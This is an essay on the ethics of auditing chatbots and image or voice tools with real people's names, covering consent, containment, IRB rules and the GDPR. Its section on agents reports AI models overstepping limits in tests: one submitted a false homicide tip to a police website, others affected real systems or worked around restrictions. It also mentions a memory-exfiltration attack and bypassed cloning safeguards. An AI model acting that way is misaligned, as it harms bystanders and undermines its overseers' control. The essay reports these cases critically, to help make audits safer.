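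The tool from ElevenLabs did best, but its filter evidently depended on who was speaking. It blocked 25 of its 40 tests, covering all five statements for each of the five American and British politicians. It blocked none of the 15 tests for the three EU politicians and made convincing clips in 14 of them.

In early 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six voice cloning tools. Its investigators used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, confirming that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI asked for more, but the investigators got around both companies' safeguards, although the Resemble AI clone was not very convincing. Consumer Reports' *Do These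 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies fail to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

ElevenLabs' safeguards would have seemed to work for someone who tested them with Joe Biden's voice, but someone who used a colleague's voice would have found almost none. The tests took place most of a year apart and the company may have changed its product in between, but the simplest explanation is that it protected a list of famous people. The weakness has persisted at some of these companies. In a July 2026 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) alleged that Speechify still checked consent with little more than a tick box.

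*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) analysed 24,105 AI-made nude or sexual images and related items, gathered over 41 days from one board on the forum 4chan, and found that people who were not celebrities had become the main targets. An audit that used only celebrity photographs would therefore test protection that most of these victims don't have.

Sometimes an audit's question is about public figures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wanted to know whether the tools could be used to disrupt elections. Its researchers needed the voices of several politicians to find a filter that covers British politicians but not French ones, which employees' voices could not have revealed. It is less clear that they needed to combine the politicians' voices with the damaging words. A harmless sentence in a politician's voice would show whether a tool blocks the voice, and the false warning about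 voting in a colleague's voice would show whether it blocks the words. Separate tests would miss a filter that blocks only the combination, but an auditor could check for that with a handful of extra clips instead of 240.

### Whether public figures accepted the risk

People who run for office accept scrutiny, unfair criticism and a fair amount of mockery, but that doesn't mean they agreed to a fake recording in which they confess to a crime, still less to a sexual image. This weakens the defence that politicians and celebrities accepted the risk of being used in audits when they entered public life. The Center for Countering Digital Hate quotes the terms of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which ban deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent and make no exception for famous people.

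The defence also assumes that people choose to become known. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, includes a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer. He complained to his country's data protection authority with the help of the digital rights group noyb, and the case made news. He is now easier to find than most private individuals, but only because a chatbot accused him and he objected. An auditor who felt free to use his name because he is easy to find would be punishing him for complaining.

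A better argument for using public figures, which doesn't depend on acceptance, is that false claims tend to harm them less. A president has a press office, journalists will check a claim about her, and one more false rumour changes little. This is a good reason to prefer a president to a caretaker when testing for false statements about voting records, but not when testing for sexual images. A press office can deny that an image is real, but it can't stop people from looking at it. The argument also gets weaker as fame declines. A town councillor is a public figure who may have no staff, and a made-up accusation would probably harm her more than it would harm the president.

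Models also treat names differently depending on how famous the person is, so results for famous people don't carry over to less famous ones. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three models short texts about a person's hobbies and asked for facts the texts did not contain, such as the person's occupation. The correct answer was that the text did not include the information. When the text used a famous person's name, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied that person's real occupation 17 per cent of the time. The rate was about 31 per cent for people with sustained public attention and about 7 per cent for those who had been in the news for a single month. Because rates differed about fourfold even within this list of the 995 most-viewed people on English Wikipedia, auditors should not use such a list to estimate how models treat a private individual such as a caretaker.

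### Invented names

Auditors can avoid these problems by inventing a name when it doesn't have to belong to anyone in particular, as in a study of how models treat different groups. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked models for advice about a person and changed only the name, using 40 names strongly associated with a race and gender. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with racial minorities and women, and worst for names associated with Black women.

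Auditors can also use invented names to test whether a model accepts false premises. If it readily discusses a lawsuit against a person who doesn't exist, it will probably also discuss a made-up lawsuit against a real person.

The first difficulty with using an invented name is making sure that no real person has it. Wang and Song built up to four control names for each of the 995 celebrities in their study, 3,906 in all. Some shared the celebrity's first name or surname, some differed from the full name by one letter, and some were entirely invented. They then checked the names against Wikidata, a public database of structured facts linked to Wikipedia, and dropped any that belonged to a person whose entry had ten or more links to Wikipedia and its sister sites.

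This screen keeps other well-known people out of the control group, as Wang and Song intended. It does not protect private individuals, most of whom have no Wikidata entry, so their names pass. Wang and Song acknowledge that a synthetic name may match a private individual's. This hardly matters in their study, because the texts were about joining a choir or growing vegetables. In an audit about crime, a match would attach the accusation to a real person without the auditor knowing.

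Asking a model whether it recognises a name doesn't reliably show whether the name belongs to a real person. Asked whether they recognised a specific real person from the name alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered yes for 5 per cent of the synthetic names, GPT-5.6 Luna for 14.5 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash for 20 per cent. Wang and Song treat this as false familiarity, and much of it surely is, but some of these names may well belong to real people who appear in the training data but are too obscure for the screen to catch. Changing one letter of a celebrity's name, such as "Jon" to "Jan", is a worse way to invent a person, because the models linked these altered names to the celebrity in 66 to 95 per cent of cases.

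Besides checking a database, a careful auditor would search the web for the full name and its near spellings, and give the invented person a town and an employer that don't exist, so that a reply can't easily fit a real namesake. However, the added details also make it easier for a model to detect that it has no information about the person.

Even a name that belongs to no one limits what an audit can test, because it has no address to leak and no history to piece together. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that typically starts from a person's full name and affiliation and assembles a profile from scattered public sources. They report that it did so within ten minutes for under $3, and that more than 90 per cent of the facts were accurate. The danger lies in combining details that are harmless separately, and an invented person has left no such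 details to combine.

Auditors who use an invented name also cannot elicit the most believable kind of false accusation, in which a model gets someone's town, job and family right and then adds a crime. Readers who know the first three details are true have good reason to believe the fourth. None of the details can be true of an invented person, so the auditor learns only that the model made something up.

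An auditor could partly get around this by publishing a short biography of an invented person on a website, much as the BBC reporter Thomas Germain did with his hot-dog contest, and checking whether a chatbot with web search adds a crime to it. But this would test only what a model adds to a page it has just retrieved. It wouldn't reproduce the effect of partly memorized training data, which seems to be the source of much of the risk to obscure people. The occupation test gives direct evidence that this kind of memory changes behaviour, since the synthetic names produced none of the unsupported answers that GPT-5.6 Luna gave for celebrities. An audit with only invented names would have missed those answers.

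### The dead, and no name at all

When a prompt names a dead person, the model returns details of that person's real life. Obituaries and archives can confirm the main facts, the record no longer changes, and the rules on personal data and research subjects mostly cover the living. A caretaker who died decades ago might be a reasonable substitute for a living one when an auditor is testing whether a model adds invented crimes to true details.

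An obscure dead person is an imperfect substitute for a living one. The text about such a person comes from obituaries, local histories and family trees, while a living caretaker appears in different kinds of text. The auditor also can't assume that the model treats the person as dead. In Wang and Song's study, the models correctly judged whether famous people were alive in 95 to 97 per cent of cases, and they would surely do worse with obscure ones. The person's children may live in the same town and have the same surname, and an invented crime could hurt them as much as it would have hurt their parent. Someone who died long ago and left no close relatives is a much better choice than someone who died last year.

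Auditors can test some behaviors without naming a real person. Before writing about Futurism's findings, Sherman asked four other chatbots whether they could provide "someone's" home address. All four refused, but ChatGPT and Gemini then explained where to look for addresses, and Gemini listed specific data brokers. The test revealed this weakness without harming anyone. A test like this is a sensible place to start, although the refusals are weaker evidence, because a model that declines a vague request may still answer a specific one.

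### The argument from necessity

Auditors who use private individuals' names without asking usually have one serious defence available, which is that they had no other way to get the answer. Put carefully, it has three premises:

1. The question needs real names.
2. No group of people who would consent could answer it.
3. The number of names is the smallest that will do.

If all three premises are true, the auditor has used strangers only as far as the question required. To justify the test, the argument must also assume that the answer is worth the risk to the people named, since a pointless question can need real names just as much as an important one. An auditor can also make the first two premises true by definition, by asking how a chatbot treats people who have not consented. The question should be one that somebody would want answered for its own sake.

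An auditor might ask whether a chatbot invents crimes for obscure people, which is clearly an important question. Invented names are sometimes enough to test this. If the chatbot makes up crimes about names it has no information on, the auditor can report the fault and stop. If it doesn't, the auditor still knows little about how it treats people it has partial information about, and needs real names to test those cases.

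The argument usually fails at its second premise. Willing people who aren't famous do exist, as the 303 EU residents who took part in Staufer and Morehouse's audit show. The audit's method would need to change for claims about crimes. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* explains that the method tests how readily a model completes a statement about someone with a given value, compared with 20 alternatives. Applying it to criminal records would mean writing 20 accusations against each volunteer. A neutral request for a biography would be kinder to the volunteers and give stronger evidence.

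Volunteers are unusual, but that skews an audit only if the model's outputs about them are unusual too. The model has no information about who signed a consent form. Its outputs can depend on how much text there is about a person, how common the name is and what language the text is in, and an auditor can recruit volunteers to match the public on all of these. Matching won't fully solve the problem for people who have old convictions or are hiding from a violent partner, because they have strong reasons not to volunteer. A false accusation or a leaked detail would also be especially dangerous for them, so theirs are the last names an auditor should enter without asking.

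The expense of recruiting volunteers is a harder objection. Suppose the chatbot invents a crime for one obscure person in 1,000. An audit that asks one question about each of 303 volunteers has only about a 26 per cent chance of finding a false accusation. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 volunteers, who would be slow and expensive to recruit, whereas copying 3,000 names from a staff directory takes an afternoon. Still, the argument from necessity works only if recruiting that many volunteers is close to impossible, not just expensive.

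The same arithmetic complicates the third premise. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects a share *p* of people, an auditor needs about 3/*p* names. The expected number of people falsely accused is then 3/*p* × *p*, or about three, whether the audit takes 300 names or 3,000. If the fault is rarer, the auditor looks up more people who are not falsely accused.

If the auditor only wants to know whether the fault exists, one accusation is enough, and stopping there keeps the test as small as possible. The auditor should write down this stopping rule beforehand and publish how many names were tried before the accusation appeared. Estimating how often the fault occurs requires testing more people, because repeated questions about the same few add little information.

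For this question, an auditor should start with invented names, then use volunteers, and turn to strangers only if the volunteers' results leave something specific unanswered. Most audits will never reach that point. People who went public after a chatbot accused them, like the Norwegian man, can also help test whether the developer's fix has worked, if they agree to it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* reports that OpenAI's system now searches current news when it looks for information, and he is among the few people for whom an auditor knows what the earlier failure looked like. These people's results can't show how common the fault is, because the auditor would be choosing them for having suffered it.

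The argument is different when the prompt contains no name and the model supplies one. An auditor who asks for examples of misconduct in a profession can't get consent in advance, because nobody knows whom the model will name. The auditor can still control how narrow the group is. A request about law professors in one country may produce the names of people who have some public standing and thousands of colleagues. If the auditor asks about caretakers at one town's schools, the group is so small that the auditor has practically picked the person.

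## Whether the test itself harms the person named

When a chatbot falsely accuses someone during an audit, the usual defence of the test is that the accusation hurt nobody, because only the auditor saw it, and the auditor knew it might be false. This defence assumes that an output can hurt someone only through a reader who believes it.

This defence mostly holds for false accusations, because a reputation consists of what other people believe. It fails for the other kinds of harmful output. An auditor who elicits an accurate home address learns where a stranger lives, and a degrading image can humiliate its subject even if every viewer knows it is fake. One court has considered a false accusation case much like the auditor's.

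### A reader who did not believe the accusation

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After more queries it produced a summary that falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of financial misconduct, and Walters sued OpenAI. Riehl was researching the original lawsuit, not auditing ChatGPT, but his position was much like an auditor's because he knew that the chatbot made things up and had the real complaint to check against. According to ABA Journal, he established within about ninety minutes that the accusation was untrue, and he never published it.

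In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, so in law it had no defamatory meaning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's memorandum *Defamation in the AI Era* lists the facts that mattered: ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and Riehl could check the answer and quickly realized it was false.

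The second ground was that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault. The judge rejected his argument that knowing about the errors was negligence in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it was. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and he did not answer OpenAI's expert evidence about its efforts to reduce errors.

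The third ground was damage, and Walters conceded that he had suffered none. He couldn't get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction. The court could not presume damage without actual malice, because the accusation involved a matter of public concern.

The ruling on belief helps auditors most. An auditor testing a chatbot for false accusations expects to find them, and so has even less reason than Riehl to take one as fact. The ruling on fault concerns OpenAI's conduct, not whether the output hurt Walters. The judge based the ruling on damage on Walters's own concession, and so didn't have to decide whether an accusation read by only one person can do damage.

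The first premise, that nobody else saw the output, is weaker than it seems. OpenAI argued early on that ChatGPT's reply did not count as publication. The court refused to dismiss the case and gave no explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers think a reply to one user may count as publication if a court treats the developer as the speaker. Even one reader could be enough to harm the person named, for example if that reader is their employer.

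English law reaches a similar result for a different reason. Libel there doesn't depend on fault, so OpenAI's second ground would not have helped it. But under section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if its publication has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing on the media-law blog Inforrm, thinks a claimant would struggle to meet this test if the only reader did not believe the statement. The test also covers likely future harm, which matters for audits. An accusation in a dataset about to go online is much more likely to do harm than one in a locked file, even if both have had the same number of readers so far.

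Both approaches depend on who reads the output. In a pending Minnesota case, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that a Google AI Overview included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. Those readers had no reason to suspect a test and no legal complaint to check the output against.

Riehl knew the accusation was false because he had a document that disproved it and he sat on the foundation's board. Other auditors may know only that an accusation could be false. An auditor who asks about a school caretaker, for example, may find no record that supports the claim, which still leaves room for doubt. If the auditor's children attend that school, the doubt could change how the auditor treats him. Most audits also have more than one reader, since research assistants, editors and fact-checkers may see the replies.

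### How an output leaves the auditor's screen

An auditor's scepticism protects the person named only while no one else sees the output. The share button is the simplest way for it to get out. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. When a user pressed the button, Grok created a web page for the conversation and left it open to search engines without warning the user. An auditor might well use the button to send a reply to a colleague or keep a copy as evidence.

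Warnings do not reliably keep chats out of search results. ChatGPT's version of the feature required users to opt in and told them their chats could appear there, but Google still indexed over 4,500 conversations before OpenAI withdrew the feature. An indexed audit transcript would put a person's full name beside an accusation on a well-known company's website. A chatbot with web search could then find the page and repeat the accusation, as ChatGPT did with the BBC reporter's invented hot-dog contest.

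Grok also replies to posts on X, where anyone can read the answer. An auditor who asks about a private individual there cannot check the reply before it is public, so the first premise is false in such a test.

Even a private chat leaves copies, because developers commonly store conversations. Staff may review some of them, and some services use them for training unless the user opts out. A single conversation probably has little effect on a model trained on trillions of words. But an auditor who sends the same false-premise prompt hundreds of times puts hundreds of copies of the accusation, in the auditor's own words, into the developer's logs.

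Chatbots with a memory feature keep another copy. Paul (2026) explains in *The Memory Heist* that Claude condensed recent conversations into a few paragraphs about the user and added them to every new chat. He then showed that an attacker could trick Claude into sending out personal details it held about him. A summary of an auditor's recent conversations might well also include details about the strangers the auditor had asked about.

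The auditor's own files are probably the most dangerous copy of the outputs, because they gather everything in one place. A spreadsheet of 600 names with an accusation beside some of them looks like a list of offenders, and anyone who copies a few rows into an email can easily leave out the column that marks the accusations as false. If the file contains home addresses, a leak does as much damage as the chatbot would have, and perhaps more, since the auditor may have confirmed which addresses are correct.

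### Agents that act on live websites

An AI agent can open web pages, fill in forms and send messages as well as reply. If an auditor asks one to find out whether somebody has a criminal record, the agent might write to the person's employer to ask. The test itself could then harm that person, because the message would reach someone outside the audit who does not share the auditor's scepticism.

There is no public record of an outside audit going wrong in exactly this way, but a developer's own test came close. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip falsely claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police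 later found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Whoever wrote them had presumably not considered that a few false sentences in a form could mislead a murder investigation.

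Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable", CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports. The tip named no suspect, but a detective who took it seriously could have lost time on it or questioned somebody who lived nearby, and the victim's family could have heard that a witness had come forward. None of these people appeared in Anthropic's prompt. The tip didn't reach investigators because it was labelled as spam, and the test's design included nothing that would have kept it from them.

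Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this as one of several kinds of unintended action, along with running commands on someone else's server and accessing data that required a fee. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't tell how common they are.

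Outside testers have had the same trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate should not carry over to an agent looking up a caretaker, because the task was hacking and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic deploys with its general-release models. But the incident shows that even independent, expert testers can fail to keep a test contained. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

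Inventing a target does not protect real people if the agent can reach the real web. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes earlier tests in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. In one, the made-up target's name matched a real company's website, and the model went there. An invented person's name could similarly lead an agent to a real person with that name.

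### Wronging someone without harming them

Suppose an auditor uploads a stranger's photograph to an image generator, tells it to undress her, and deletes the result without opening it. Nobody ever sees the picture, and she never hears about it. Whether the auditor has done anything to her depends on whether a person can be wronged without being harmed.

To harm someone is to leave her worse off than she would otherwise have been, while to wrong her is to violate her rights. A new café may harm the owner of the café next door by taking his customers, but it doesn't wrong him. A landlord who lets himself into a tenant's flat, looks through her drawers and puts everything back has wronged her, even if she never finds out.

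People who think the auditor wrongs the woman in the photograph can compare the auditor to the landlord. It is up to her whether anyone makes a sexual picture from her face, and the auditor made that decision for her. Deleting the file afterwards limits the consequences, but she still had no say. Most people who learned of such a test would probably object to more than the risk of a leak. And if the auditor avoided asking her because she would surely have said no, the auditor ran the test knowing she would refuse.

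The obvious reply is that the landlord intrudes on something, while the auditor never looks at the woman's body and learns nothing about her. On this view, the deleted picture is closer to a passing thought, and people have no right to control how strangers imagine them. An auditor who hopes the service will refuse, and wants the developer to fix it if it doesn't, also shows her none of the contempt that makes these images so offensive. She may even benefit from the test, since without a fix the service might produce the same picture for somebody who knows her.

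The comparison with imagination is the weaker part of this reply. Imagining someone leaves no file and involves no company, whereas the generated image exists on a server that the auditor doesn't control. The auditor can delete a download but usually can't confirm that the developer has deleted its copy, and so can hardly ever be certain that the image is gone and that nobody saw it. The argument from purpose is better, but it justifies running the test more than it justifies using her photograph. The Reuters reporters showed that tests on willing subjects can answer the question, so even an auditor who doubts that the woman has been wronged has little reason to risk wronging her.

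Defamation law doesn't settle the matter because it concerns harm to reputation. In a class action filed against xAI in January 2026, a woman alleges that Grok's sexualised images of her "gave the false impression" that someone had photographed her that way. An image that nobody sees gives no impression, so under this theory the auditor's test would do no wrong. That is a limit of the theory, and the person depicted in the test may still have a complaint.

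The argument that an auditor has wronged the person named is much weaker when the auditor asks a neutral question about a caretaker and gets a false accusation back. People are entitled to ask who somebody is, and the auditor neither wanted the accusation nor wrote it. Ordering the model to write that the caretaker committed a crime is closer to the image case, because the auditor has chosen to have a falsehood written about a particular person. Asking for a home address falls in between. An address isn't degrading, but the auditor is deliberately seeking something the person may have good reason to keep from strangers.

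### Containing the test

The evidence supports some fairly simple precautions, most of which cost little.

1. Before sending any prompts, read how long the service keeps conversations and whether it trains on them. Opt out of training, turn memory off and use an account that exists only for the audit.
2. Save replies as local files and never use the share button, even to send a reply to a colleague.
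3. Put questions about private individuals to a private chat and not to a chatbot that answers in public. If the public version is what needs testing, use volunteers who have agreed to a public reply.
4. Replace names with codes in the results file and keep the key separately. Record "correct address" or "accusation, no support found" in place of the full text wherever that is enough for the analysis, and delete the rest once the checks are done.
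5. Keep the number of readers small, and leave out anyone who knows the person.
6. For sexual images, use only consenting adults. If the question is whether the service refuses, record that and don't circulate the picture.
7. Give an agent copies of web pages instead of the live web. If it must go online, block forms and messages in the software, since a written instruction may leave a gap. In most of the cases that Anthropic reported, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.
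8. Read an agent's logs on the day of the test, while there is still time to withdraw a false message before somebody acts on it.

Anthropic went further and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably detected such behaviour. An auditor testing what a search-connected chatbot produces about people can't do that, because search is part of the test. But searching only requires reading pages, so the auditor can leave search on and choose a version of the service that can't submit forms.

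## Whether the person named is a research subject

A university auditor who wants to ask a chatbot about a school caretaker may first have to go to the ethics board that reviews research on people (in America, an institutional review board, or IRB). The board has to review the audit only if the caretaker counts as a "human subject". Under the American definition, he probably doesn't if the chatbot only accuses him of an invented crime. European data protection law uses a different definition, which usually covers him.

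### The American definition

The definition belongs to the Common Rule, which governs research that US federal agencies conduct or fund. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is one of the agencies that apply it, and HHS's *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) gives the wording. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator conducting research either

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the individual, and then uses, studies or analyses it, or
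- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

(The rule also covers biological samples, which don't matter here.) Each part of this can decide whether an audit needs review.

**Research** means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. Planning 600 prompts to estimate how often a model invents crimes fits this definition, but typing one name into a chatbot out of curiosity doesn't.

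**A living individual** leaves out the dead, and it leaves out invented people as long as nobody real has the name.

Auditors are most likely to rely on the phrase **about whom**. They can argue that the study is about the model, since they want its error rate and have no interest in the caretaker. Boards do accept such arguments. If a researcher asks a hospital manager how many beds the hospital has, the manager isn't a human subject, because the answer is about the hospital. But the phrase concerns the information an investigator obtains, whatever the study concludes from it. Patients in a trial of a new scanner are human subjects even though the trial is about the scanner, because the scans contain information about them. Likewise, a spreadsheet that links the caretaker to a theft contains a statement about him. The auditor's purpose is therefore a weak reason to exclude the caretaker,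 and whether he is a human subject depends on the rest of the definition.

**Interaction** includes communication and interpersonal contact, and typing someone's name into a chatbot involves neither. **Intervention** includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Ordinary prompting doesn't come close to that, but an auditor would if they put up a false web page about a real caretaker to see whether a chatbot would repeat it.

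This part of the definition perversely requires auditors to get a review if they ask people first, but may not if they say nothing to them. The 303 volunteers in Staufer and Morehouse's audit checked what GPT-4o produced about them, so they would clearly be human subjects under the American rule. An auditor who uses strangers and never contacts them has no interaction with them, so that test is not met. If the auditor then phones the caretaker to ask whether the accusation is true, the call is an interaction and the caretaker probably becomes a human subject.

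### Whether an invented crime is private information

If the auditor did not interact with the caretaker, the caretaker is a human subject only if the auditor obtained or generated identifiable private information about him. He is identifiable because the auditor typed his name.

A false accusation is less obviously information, and the rule doesn't define the word. People often speak of false information, though, and a wrong diagnosis in a hospital file is still information about the patient, even if one could say that the auditor has learned only about the chatbot and not about the caretaker.

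The word "generates", a fairly recent addition, seems to favour the caretaker, since a prompt does generate a statement about him. The older definition, quoted in *FAQs from Applicants* from the US National Institutes of Health, covered only investigators who "obtain" such information, although officials interpreted that to include studying information the investigator already had. The revised rule also requires agencies to assess regularly which "analytic technologies or techniques" can generate identifiable private information. The obvious example is sequencing a DNA sample, which produces true facts about someone, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of a machine that produces false ones.

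The word "private" is harder to apply. It includes information about behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, and information that somebody provided for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. An invented theft fits neither description, because the caretaker didn't commit it and never told anyone about it in confidence. Since the definition uses the word "includes", a board could count other kinds of information as private. But a board that reads the definition literally will conclude that he isn't a human subject, even though he could lose his job over the accusation.

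Accurate information is more likely to qualify. An unlisted phone number that the caretaker gave to a clinic fits the definition well. A home address is harder to classify, because he may have given it to someone for a specific purpose, but he can hardly expect it to stay private if data brokers already sell it. A real conviction usually appears in a public court record and so does not qualify. The rule can therefore protect someone against the leak of a phone number but not against a false accusation of a serious crime, even though the accusation is the more serious harm.

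A board can partly avoid this problem because it has to decide before the test, when nobody knows what the chatbot will produce. A request for a biography might produce a real diagnosis as easily as an invented theft. The auditor should describe in the application the worst plausible reply and let the board judge the study on that.

Even if the caretaker is a human subject, the auditors may not need the caretaker's consent. A board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. HHS defines minimal risk by comparison with the harm and discomfort people ordinarily encounter in daily life. A neutral question in a private chat arguably meets this standard, since employers, landlords and people going on first dates constantly look others up, but requesting a sexual image of someone does not.

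### The exclusion of journalism and biography

The Common Rule excludes some activities from its definition of research, including journalism, biography, oral history and legal research, provided that they "focus directly on the specific individuals" they collect information about. In draft guidance from July 2018, HHS explains that this depends on the purpose and design of the work, not the academic field. The rule covers an anthropologist who interviews a fisherman to describe his village, but not a biographer who interviews him to tell his life story.

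An article about how Google's AI Overview affected Ashley MacIsaac would qualify for the exclusion, even if a professor wrote it. When Futurism tested Grok, however, it had no particular interest in the 33 private individuals whose names it entered, and used them to find out how Grok treats everyday people. If a professor at a federally funded university ran the same test, the exclusion probably wouldn't apply, and a board might have to review it.

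Futurism didn't need the exclusion, because the Common Rule applies to research that the federal government conducts or supports, which normally doesn't include a news site's work. So the same 33 names might go to a review committee at a university but only to an editor at a news site. This difference reflects the rule's scope more than any view that journalism is harmless.

In its draft guidance, HHS accepts that journalists and biographers sometimes set out to expose a person, who may lose a job as a result, and says that a duty to minimise risks to that person would be inappropriate. This is a good reason to leave investigative reporting alone, but it doesn't apply to the caretaker, because the auditor isn't trying to expose him, has no evidence that he did anything wrong, and could learn much the same from a volunteer. A reporter who runs an audit has as much reason as a professor to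 keep the harm low.

The Oral History Association's *Information about IRBs and Oral History* points out that "deemed not to be research" is a definition for one compliance code and involves no value judgment. "Not a human subject" has the same limited meaning. It determines whether a particular committee has to review the study, but not what the auditor owes the person.

### Encore and people who never took part

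Computer scientists had a version of this dispute in 2015, over a system called Encore that measured internet censorship. Its creators, Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster, asked website owners to add a short piece of code to their pages. When someone opened a page, the code made their browser try to load something from a site that a government might be blocking, and then report whether it had loaded. The visitors usually did not know this was happening. Burnett and Feamster gathered measurements from more than 88,000 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran.

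The ethics boards at Georgia Tech and Princeton declined to review Encore because they did not consider it human-subjects research. This was a defensible reading of the definition, since the researchers wanted to learn about the censors, never communicated with the visitors, and collected very little about them. But Encore could have made a visitor appear to open a banned website in a country that punishes people for doing so.

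The selection committee for SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, accepted the paper but printed a statement above it saying that the experiments raised ethical concerns and that the committee did not endorse them. Burnett and Feamster argued that web pages make browsers contact outside sites all the time, so a few more requests would hardly stand out. They had also narrowed their tests to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which many ordinary pages contact anyway. No visitor is known to have suffered because of Encore, but the researchers had no reliable way of finding out because they didn't know who the visitors were.

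Like Encore, a chatbot audit studies a system, and the people it puts at risk are only a means of measuring that system. But an auditor can usually choose whose name to type, while Burnett and Feamster couldn't choose who would open a web page.

The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 as ethical guidance for computer research, addresses this gap. It adapts the principles behind the older medical and behavioural rules (respect for persons, beneficence and justice) and adds respect for law and the public interest. Its principle of respect for persons covers "individuals who are not targets of research yet are impacted". Researchers should identify whom a study could affect, weigh the risks to those people as well as to participants, and plan what to do if something goes wrong.

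The guidance has no legal force, but it fits the caretaker much better than the Common Rule does. It applies to him if the test could hurt him, even if he isn't a participant and the accusation isn't private information. It also applies, on the same basis, to a namesake if the chatbot mistakenly attaches the accusation to him, and to anyone the chatbot brings up without being asked.

### How boards differ in practice

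Auditors who do go to a board can't be sure what it will decide. Proferes and Walker, in *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs*, cite an earlier survey of American boards by Jessica Vitak and colleagues, which found "a lack of consensus among IRB staff about what should be reviewed" in research on social media. Staff disagreed about whether public posts fell under the definition.

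Proferes and Walker surveyed 52 researchers who had used public Twitter data. Of the 48 who answered a question about ethics review, 27 had taken such work through one. Of the 29 who described the strictest review they had faced, 14 said the board had declared the work exempt, and only four had gone through a full review. Three had worked under a board that required consent before they collected posts.

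Some researchers did more than their boards required. Six of 45 had asked users for consent without having to, and 10 of 46 had told users about the research in some other way. One said that people should be "ok with it" if their words appear in identifiable form, whatever the board thinks. The sample is small, and these shares are probably higher than among researchers generally because people who care about research ethics are more likely to fill in a survey about it.

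These disagreements were about public posts that people had written themselves. A machine-written false accusation about someone fits the definition even less clearly, so boards will probably disagree at least as much about it. An auditor at a cautious university may have to wait months for approval of a test that a colleague elsewhere can run the same afternoon.

By contrast, one researcher in the survey said that a national data review board had asked them to post a public explanation of the project and to let users see and withdraw their data. The respondent added that this was new since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law.

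### False statements as personal data

Whether the GDPR applies depends on whether the auditor is handling personal data, not on whether the caretaker is a research subject. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It can be public, like a job title, and it can be false. As Binns and Edwards explain, anyone responsible for personal data has a duty to keep it accurate, and people have a right to get inaccurate data corrected. Neither would make sense if the law didn't cover false statements.

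Some regulators have doubted that this extends to language models. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a model holds no personal data because it contains only fragments of words and abstract numbers. Binns and Edwards reject most of this. An encrypted file is also unreadable until someone decrypts it, but it is still personal data for anyone who has the key.

They do accept one part of the argument. If a model has no information about any Mia Müller and writes that she lied only because it associates both halves of her name with lying, the output may refer to nobody, even if real Mia Müllers exist. A false accusation against a caretaker with no online presence could be such a case. But this doesn't help the auditor much, because the auditor typed the name with one particular caretaker in mind and saved the reply next to the name in a spreadsheet, so the recorded accusation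 relates to him.

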